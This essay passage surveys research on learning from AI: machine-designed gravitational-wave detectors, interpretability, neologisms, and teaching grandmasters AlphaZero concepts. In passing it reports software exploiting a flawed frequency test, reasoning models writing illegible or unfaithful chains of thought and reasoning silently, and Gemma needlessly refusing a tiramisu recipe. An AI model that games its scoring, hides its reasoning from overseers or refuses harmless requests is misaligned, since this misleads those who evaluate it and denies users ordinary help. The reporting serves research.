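Krenn then turned to a much larger instrument, the gravitational-wave detector. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and back. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters the light that comes out.

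There are more than 100 million ways to lay out a gravitational wave detector with ten mirrors and beam splitters, too many to try one by one. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) instead uses a simulated grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors, in which every part has adjustable properties. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the software could change the layout gradually by adjusting numbers. It started from thousands of mostly random settings, improved them a little at a time, and deleted parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

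The baseline for comparison was Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, with more than 50 of its settings optimised for each type of signal. The software found about 50 designs that outperformed this baseline. At their best frequencies, the leading designs for four types of signal were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager.

The largest gain was for signals from neutron stars that have just merged. Averaged over the relevant frequencies, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive. It could detect the same event from 4.1 times as far away, and so cover 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, which describes the version published in 2025, puts this gain at about 50 times, and the gain for a general-purpose detector at two to five times. Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimised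 LIGO, gave Quanta Magazine a more modest estimate, that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had had the ideas the software produced.

All these figures come from simulations. Heat in the mirror coatings at first caused too much noise in the simplified designs, so the researchers had to lengthen some of the light paths.

Adhikari said that the first layouts were "just a mess". The group found a way to clean up the results, but he said he would still have called the design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. The group needed months to understand how the design worked. It sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reached the detector. They realised that this probably used a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

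Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. The one for supernovae contains a pair of mirrors that weigh only ten grams each. A mirror with so little mass moves when light pushes on it, which changes the light's path and therefore the force of the next push. The mirror behaves as if it were on a spring, and the signal grows about a thousandfold while the noise grows only a little. To check this explanation, the researchers gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulation, so that light could not move it, and the amplification disappeared. This amounts to understanding the effect, because they had explained it and shown what would happen under other conditions. The design for merged neutron stars was harder to explain. The researchers gave up half of its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain, so some of what made the original so good may still be unexplained.

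This success is hard to reconcile with Krenn's later statement that half a year of analysis had not given the group the big picture. Both can be true if the group understood the parts of some designs but had no general idea that would let them devise the next one without the software. Also, only three of about fifty designs had been explained, so many could still puzzle them.

Krenn and Champion expect such cases to become more common. They compare this to a short story by Ted Chiang, published in *Nature* in 2000, in which ordinary scientists have given up original research and instead interpret the work of "metahumans" with far greater mental powers. Still, Krenn and Champion are confident that when a machine's solution beats every human one, it must contain new ideas that people can learn.

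A machine design that scores well may not contain an idea people can learn from. In the detector project, when the software tested designs at too few frequencies, it produced some with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. These designs scored very well but showed only that the test was flawed. A design can also be good because hundreds of settings happen to work well together, without any idea that someone could explain apart from the settings themselves.

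### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues examined a model whose scoring had no such flaw, in a case where the theory is well known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be but not explain why. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

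They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained their network to predict each body's next position from its earlier ones. The network's predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned more than positions by training it further on one per cent of the forces in our solar system and having it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, whereas a physicist who knew the force on a planet at a few points of its orbit could use Newton's law to work out the others. They then trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had software look for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which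 resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass.

As a check, they trained another model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from it every time, so the search was not at fault. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original network was given only positions. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network lacked some of the information it needed. But the missing masses cannot explain why three of the five formulas do not contain distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

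An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only as much as they need to make their predictions. Vafa and colleagues started with networks trained on records of games. Nearly all the moves these networks predicted were legal. The researchers then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board were frequently the same as on the real one. If rules of thumb are enough for accurate predictions, training for accuracy does not favor replacing them with a single law.

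The study shows that nearly perfect predictions are not evidence that a model contains a theory people can understand. It does not show that networks can never contain a law, because it tested only one fairly small network on orbits. Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 Pablo Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a different kind of network, after building Newton's laws of motion into it. Researchers who searched the orbit network for a law and found only nonsense might just as easily have made the reverse mistake and decided that planetary motion is too complicated for people to understand, even though the law can be written on one line.

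Even a short formula may not be enough for understanding. Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and his colleagues used machine learning to find an equation for the density of clumps of dark matter, the unseen matter that affects how galaxies grow. It fits the data better than the equation people had devised, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it was "lacking the story about how you get there". Physicists can read the equation and calculate with it, but someone still has to explain why it holds, roughly as was the case with Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

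### Whether prediction is crowding out explanation

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, Kepler and others found equations, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which the equations follow. The best-known early AI systems for physics searched for equations, while the most prominent recent ones, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make excellent predictions without producing any. The paper's table of discoveries by people and machines includes no machine example of a new mathematical framework.

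They also explain why this might slow physics down. When a theory makes claims about how something works, physicists can find the particular claim that is wrong and replace it. When an opaque model makes a bad prediction, its developers retrain it, and nobody learns which assumption failed.

Their essay is a broad sketch based on famous examples, and they admit that research on equations continues. They attribute the change to incentives, because developers choose systems that predict well and usually don't need an explanation. If they are right, the technology itself does not force scientists to give up explanations, and Krenn's work supports this. He and his colleagues built Theseus partly to get answers they could understand, and according to Scientific American it is also orders of magnitude faster than the program whose designs had taken them weeks to understand.

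## Whether machines reason in concepts that people can learn

The two unexplained numbers in the double-pendulum experiment might reflect a distinction that physicists have never made. How much people can learn from a machine depends partly on whether they already have the concepts it uses or could acquire them.

### What it means for a network to have a concept

Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a pattern of activity linked to the word "spider" appears partway through the computation, even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

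A network has a concept, in the sense used here, if a pattern in its internal activity tracks some distinction and affects what the network does. Pierucci and colleagues require both. Any set of internal states, such as all those in which the twelfth number exceeds 0.3, defines a distinction, but the network doesn't use most of these sets. A pattern can also reliably accompany something in the input but have little effect on the output, so researchers remove or swap a pattern and see what changes.

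They can do this without knowing what the pattern means. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a program's result. All four overturn an expectation, but the model might be using a more exact distinction that nobody has a word for.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses a diagram that Been Kim drew in 2022, in which two overlapping circles show the concepts people have and the concepts machines have. Some concepts are shared, some are only human, and some are only machine. The paper's example of a possible machine-only concept is whatever lay behind move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and AlphaGo won the game,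 but by 2025 nobody had identified the general idea behind the move.

They also expect many apparently shared concepts to differ on closer inspection. OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity rose and fell with how positive a text was, and called it the sentiment neuron. Despite its name, the unit may not track exactly what people mean by sentiment.

People may eventually learn a concept that only machines have now, just as they learned the concept of a molecule. Sometimes people lack only the word for a concept. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses "blue" for both. English speakers can see the difference, so they could learn the Russian words quickly. Learning a distinction they had never noticed would be much harder.

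### Reasons to expect the same concepts

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that people and machines will often arrive at the same concepts because they live in the same world. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. The temperature and pressure of a box of gas have predictable effects across the room, while the exact positions of its molecules have almost none. Anything with limited memory that has to predict the gas's effects does well to keep track of those two numbers and ignore the rest. Wentworth expects many kinds of minds to settle on roughly the same summaries, and he expects these to include people's everyday concepts.

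The argument is strongest when people and machines observe similar things and want to predict similar things. Otherwise they may need different summaries. For example, an electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, which is quite unlike human smell. A network may also predict well without the best summary, as Vafa and colleagues' orbit model did without Newton's law.

Huh and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of agreement in trained networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks improve, they represent data in more similar ways, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato, who thought the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality.

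Two networks may describe the same picture with lists of numbers of different lengths, so researchers cannot compare the numbers directly and instead compare which things each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest. The score is the average fraction of pictures in the first list whose captions appear in the second, so it is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never overlap. Picking neighbours at random would give about 0.01.

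Scores rose as the language models got better, but the highest was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement that left much unexplained.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items and found a weaker link between better language models and higher scores. A larger collection is a stricter test. If it contains only a few dogs, two models can give a beagle the same nearest neighbours just by grouping dogs together, but if it contains thousands, both models must also place the same dogs closest to the beagle. With a million items, random picking would give a score of about 0.00001. A score of 0.01 is therefore a thousand times better than chance, though 99 per cent of the neighbours still differ. The paper calls this partial, coarse agreement rather than convergence.

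Researchers disagree about what exactly the networks have in common. Two networks might agree on which items are closest together but not on the distances between all of them. According to Pierucci and colleagues, when Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the measures for model size, agreement about near neighbours survived, but much of the evidence for wider agreement disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) replies that models also agree about a tree of links that connects all the items, though much less about exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that this tree mostly repeats information about each item's single nearest neighbour. It also argues that the correction for model size may have removed the evidence of wider agreement, so the question remains open.

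*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but doubts that the models and their capacity can fully explain the convergence, because it also depends on the data researchers use. Few people in this debate deny that different networks agree far more often than they would by chance. But agreement on coarse distinctions, such as that between a dog and a car, is less interesting to people who hope to learn from machines, because they already know those distinctions. A new scientific concept is more likely to involve fine distinctions, where the evidence for agreement is weakest.

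Two networks could also converge on a distinction that no person has ever drawn, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, so agreement between networks does not show that they share concepts with people. Many methods for finding concepts inside networks start from a human label, such as "refusal" or "truth", and look for a matching pattern, so they will not find a concept that has no label. The familiar concepts that researchers keep finding are therefore weaker evidence of overlap with human concepts than they seem.

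### Olah's conjecture

Hewitt and colleagues grant that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen again as machines move ahead. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, had already made a similar conjecture, which Evan Hubinger relayed in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*.

Very simple models are easy to read because each number has an obvious role. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, which Olah attributes to their lacking the capacity for the concepts they need and using muddled substitutes. Larger models still can form the proper concepts, so they become easier to read again. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after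 which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was pretty accurate. Olah also explained that "alien" concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but would "take more and more effort to understand". He was therefore predicting a practical limit, which is much weaker than cognitive closure. Hubinger thought that people with AI assistants might be able to keep making the effort.

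In a comment on the same post, Daniel Filan objected that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring. He also considered the evidence from image classifiers weak, and later studies support him. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared image models of different sizes and found little or no difference in how interpretable they were. The newest designs were less interpretable than the oldest one tested, GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah had cited as a sign of progress.

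*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well people could interpret six more recent image models, using 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Participants predicted where in a new picture a model's feature would respond and described what the feature represented. The four general-purpose models were consistently harder to interpret than models of the same size trained on labelled pictures. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark in the study. Features that responded to a small part of the picture were easier to interpret, as were models whose broad categories roughly matched people's.

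Neither study found the improvement that Olah expected below human level, at least for pictures. The studies hardly test the rest of his conjecture, because people are already very good at recognising things in pictures. A better test would use a task at which machines are far better than people, such as Go, which Filan suggested. Players had changed their opinions about many openings by studying the moves and winning chances that strong programs gave. But as far as he knew when he wrote, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. In chess, researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so the best human players can learn at least some concepts from a superhuman system.

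### Reasoning that models write out

People might not need to look inside a network if the model wrote down how it reached its answer. Many language models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, usually in a human language because they learned to write from human text.

Developers often give such a model problems with known solutions and reward it when the final answer is right. Suppose one attempt reaches the right answer in clear English, and another reaches it in a mixture of English, Chinese and private abbreviations. Both get the same reward, so the training does not favour the first. If the developers also reward brevity, it may even favour the second. The model may keep its reasoning readable out of habit, but this kind of training would not correct it if it stopped.

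The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025, by rewarding results rather than showing worked examples. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly.

In October 2025 Arun Jose reported that many of the 14 reasoning models he studied, though not Claude, wrote passages that neither people nor other AI models could easily follow, and then gave readable answers. Harder questions made the reasoning less legible. When models had to work from only the legible parts, their accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. The same month, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI model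 to grade the reasoning of several leading models and found it highly legible. So training on results can make reasoning less legible, but the effect seems to vary a great deal between models.

Legible reasoning can still be misleading. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes a tidy derivation has written something legible but not faithful, because the derivation is not how she got the answer. Another student's private shorthand may be a faithful record that nobody else can read. Jose's and Emmons's grades measure how easily someone can follow the text. Testing whether the text matches the computation requires other methods, such as changing something inside the model.

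### Concepts that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published such tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the model's internal activity affects its chance of producing that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages to find the pattern that makes the word more likely in general, not just in one passage. The spider and ant patterns came from this method. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that a few of these patterns can form the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of rates of change that they used.

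The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, but in one experiment it influenced the model's answers far more than the rest did. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the activity for one concept with the activity for another, either inside the J-space or outside it. The new concept was among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they changed the J-space part, but in only 5 per cent when they changed the rest at the same strength.

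Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell to nearly zero. In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then called the language French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish, much as people speak their native language without thinking about which language it is.

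This is encouraging for people hoping to follow a machine's reasoning, because many of the intermediate steps seem to involve patterns that people can label with ordinary words. It is also good evidence that a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Claude worked out 3² − 2, as instructed, while copying a sentence about a painting. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared inside the model, but it wrote only the sentence.

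However, the method could not have found a concept that only machines use, because each pattern corresponds to a single token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. It can miss even familiar ideas that take several words to express. More than nine-tenths of the variation lies outside the J-space. Some of that variation handles routine work such as grammar, and nobody knows how much of the rest consists of distinctions people would find useful. A label also gives only a rough idea of a pattern's meaning, for the same reason that Hewitt and colleagues distrust the name "sentiment neuron".

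### New words for machine concepts

Kim said in a 2022 keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, that the ultimate goal was a language that would let people learn from AI. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose to build one by coining words. They prefer a new word to a long description in existing words because a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse", and because it turns a complicated idea into a single chunk. The word has to be general enough to reuse, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, but not as vague as "thing".

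A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To teach it a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one new list and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with two responses, one that has the quality they want and one that lacks it. They then train the new list until the word makes the first kind of response more likely. The model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

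One of their new words meant "varied". When they asked a model called Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having guessed a number picked at random, while random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance after ten guesses. Gemma's guesses became much more varied when the request included the new word.

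That word taught the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model instead, they had Gemma score its own responses out of five and trained a new word on the difference between the highest and lowest scores. When they asked for an "extremely good" response, with the new word replacing "good", Gemma wrote effusive text that it scored at 3.8 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average fell to 3.2, and in one case Gemma refused on safety grounds to give a tiramisu recipe. This tells people something about how Gemma scores responses, but they could have learned it by reading a few dozen responses.

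Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple qualities, including flattery, brevity and giving wrong answers. On average, the words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its usual responses to the training examples. The researchers then had another model condense the first model's answers about each word into a description, which they used in place of the word. The descriptions worked nearly as well, closing 83 per cent of the gap.

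Single-word synonyms did much worse on average, and some of them make no sense to people. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in one sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so a description can work on a model without teaching people anything.

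The researchers chose all seven qualities themselves, so none of these words stood for a machine-only concept. They came closer with a word for responses that would be more probable than a reference answer under a stronger model, a quality that is hard to define in ordinary terms. With the new word, Gemma produced such responses 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it was given five examples instead. But this measures how well Gemma learned the word, and a person reading those responses might not see what they had in common.

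To show that a person had learned such a word, researchers would have to test her on new cases. Suppose a network that predicts whether materials will crack uses a pattern that no engineer recognises. The researchers could name the pattern and teach it to engineers with examples. The engineers would then sort materials they had not seen before, predict what the network would do if someone strengthened the pattern, and use the idea to design a tougher material. A second group should study the same examples without the name, and a third with names assigned at random, to check whether practice alone explains any improvement. Some of the new cases should also have the pattern without its most obvious sign, or the sign without the pattern. If most of the examples were shiny, an engineer might sort nearly all of them correctly by looking for shine.

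## Experiments in teaching people what machines have found

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed judging learning programs partly by how well they teach. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would have by studying the data alone.

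Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the last requirement as a number. Researchers divide people at random into two groups. One group briefly studies some examples, and the other studies the machine's explanation. Both then face new cases without their study material, and

effect of the explanation = mean score with the explanation − mean score without it.

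Suppose a program has found in old tide records that the largest tides come within a couple of days of a new or full moon. Twenty-five people study a sample of the records, and another 25 study the program's rule. Everyone then predicts whether the tide will be unusually large on each of 20 new dates. If the first group averages 55 per cent correct and the second 80, the effect of the rule is 25 percentage points. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 20 × √(2/25), or about 6 points. So a 25-point effect is very unlikely to be luck, while a 5-point effect could easily be. The effect can also be negative, if people do worse with the rule than without it.

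Someone could score 80 per cent on this test without knowing why the Moon affects the tides. Michie's criterion measures success on new cases, which is only one sign of understanding. Researchers can make the criterion more demanding by adding what-if questions, such as how the tides would change if the Moon were twice as far away.

### Chess endgames and logic programs

In the 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the best move in every chess position with a king and two bishops against a king and knight. His database showed that the bishops nearly always win, though experts had long believed that the player with the knight could often draw. Capturing the knight can take 66 moves, even with perfect play. John Roycroft, an English authority on endgames, tried to learn how to win this endgame by studying the database. He could look up the right move in any position, but the database did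 not explain the moves, and long study did not make him a reliable player of the endgame.

Explicit rules did not always help either. Other researchers had software learn decision trees, which classify a chess position through a series of tests. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions that chess experts struggled to understand these trees because they were so complex. The software was a strong learner by Michie's standard but not an ultra-strong one.

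In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first experiment to meet the full criterion. They used inductive logic programming, in which software searches for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Given a family tree and some examples of grandparents, such software could learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, participants could not reliably work out a relation like this from examples, but they could apply the software's definition to new cases. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated.

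### When explanations do harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then asked whether a machine's explanation could make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying cells and win by holding three on the same island or three with the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two moves. Some also studied text and pictures based on rules that a program called MIPlain had learned.

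MIPlain's rules depend on the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To force a win, a player makes a move that gives her two pairs and leaves her opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other on her next turn.

An earlier program learned the same strategy without this concept. Its rule was, roughly, to find a move after which the opponent cannot win immediately and cannot stop the player from winning on her next turn. With four empty squares, someone following that rule has to consider four replies and up to three moves after each. Someone who has the concept of a pair only has to count pairs on the board.

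People who studied a suitable explanation did significantly better than people who learned by themselves, but people who studied an unsuitable one did significantly worse. Ai and colleagues say that a helpful explanation has to fall within a "cognitive window", meaning that the theory must be short enough to learn and using it must not require people to keep track of too many steps. In the 2025 paper, they say that an explanation does harm when it takes more mental effort than solving the problem unaided, so even an accurate one can do harm if the problem is easy.

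These limits apply to a short lesson. A participant new to the Island Game has not had time to turn its rules into familiar chunks. People would also fail to understand most theories in physics if they had only a few minutes to study them, including theories that physicists now understand well.

### Sorting lists and finding faults

Two later studies applied the method outside games. In the first, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), software learned a theory of sorting called merge sort, which builds a sorted list by combining shorter ones. To merge 2, 7 with 3, 5, one repeatedly takes the smaller of the two front numbers, which gives 2, 3, 5, 7. Ai and colleagues taught the theory in stages, and they report that the sequence of explanations helped people rediscover the whole method. Researchers may therefore be able to bring a complicated theory within the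 cognitive window by teaching its parts first.

The researchers had written the templates for these explanations by hand, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. For the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues had language models write them instead. The task was to choose the best first test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Suppose any one of eight parts might be faulty. A test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, whatever the result, and two more tests that each halve the remaining parts find the fault. A test that checks a single part gives only about 0.54 bits on average, because it usually leaves seven parts that could be faulty. Participants learned the strategy on circuits, then also had to apply it to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

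The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Forty had no explanation, 62 studied one that the language models had written, and 42 studied a short one by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done best on the first problem, those with the expert explanation did better on circuits than either other group. But this analysis had fewer than 20 people per group on average, and the researchers tried several such ways of dividing the participants, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

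The language models' ratings of the explanations were misleading. Three models acting as judges rated the machine-written explanations higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people in the earlier studies. The judges were instructed to reward depth and detail, and apparently did not penalise explanations that were too long for the task. The models in the trial date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. Still, the result shows that an AI system's approval of an explanation can't replace testing it on people.

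All these experiments, like trials of AI tutors, taught things that somebody already understood. Any computer scientist could have explained merge sort without the software. To test whether people can learn something that only a machine has found, researchers must start with a machine that is better than every human expert.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) chose chess for this reason in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that tries out continuations. For each position, the search picks one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is often a general reason for the choice, such as more active pieces, and that this reason is reflected in the network's activity.

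The activity in a layer of the network is a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one layer the researchers studied. They represented a concept as a direction, a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a position's score for that concept. The researchers looked for the weights with the smallest total size that still gave each position in the preferred line a higher score than the matching position in a rejected line. Minimizing the total size makes most of the weights zero.

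Suppose a network's activity consists of only two numbers, which are (3, 1) and (4, 2) for the positions in the preferred line and (1, 4) and (2, 2) for those in the rejected line. The weights (1, 0) work because 3 is greater than 1 and 4 is greater than 2. The concept doesn't depend on the second number. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Such a direction may represent an idea that every chess player knows, or it may fit only one position. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

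They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in less than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

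The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions into the network to compare AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In the same layer, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions during AlphaZero's games and 7,857 during the human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

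"Novel" here means that a concept is poorly represented in a sample of grandmasters' games. This is good evidence that grandmasters rarely use the concept, but they could know it and choose not to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters who took part had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, which nobody named or described to them. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase usually had four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

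In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it looks like. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

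All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, but its counts work out at 9. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

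Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error for such results cannot be below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still evidence of a real improvement, but much weaker evidence than the reported standard error implies.

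The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have led the players to look for strange moves in general. They think this second effect is less likely in top players, who look for strange moves anyway. The player with the lowest first score also gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, as one would expect if luck had played a part in the first phase.

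A control group would have helped to settle this. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising but unrelated positions, then tried the same final puzzles. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the student networks. Networks trained on examples of one concept improved faster, even on random positions, than networks trained on random positions. This suggests that well-chosen examples can improve play in general, so the grandmasters' gains may not be specific to the concepts they studied.

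The study also did not test whether the players could explain what they had learned. One grandmaster explained well how an AlphaZero queen move stopped a knight from advancing and prepared a pawn move on the other side of the board, but that explanation covers only a single move. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common, or what makes them examples of one distinct concept. The study is encouraging evidence that the best players can learn something new from AlphaZero's inner workings, but a concept is hard to teach to the next generation of players if nobody can state it.

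### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Many more people have learned from Go programs, though no experimenter controlled what they studied. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge each move against the alternatives. According to Scientific American, the quality of play stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo beat leading players in 2016 and 2017.

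The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a study of nearly 750,000 moves in which Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found a similar rise. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the improvement followed the release of a free program in early 2017. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

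The same article uses Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, as a rough control group. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did, so the improvement was probably not just part of a general trend. The comparison isn't perfect, because military service could interfere with a player's training in other ways.

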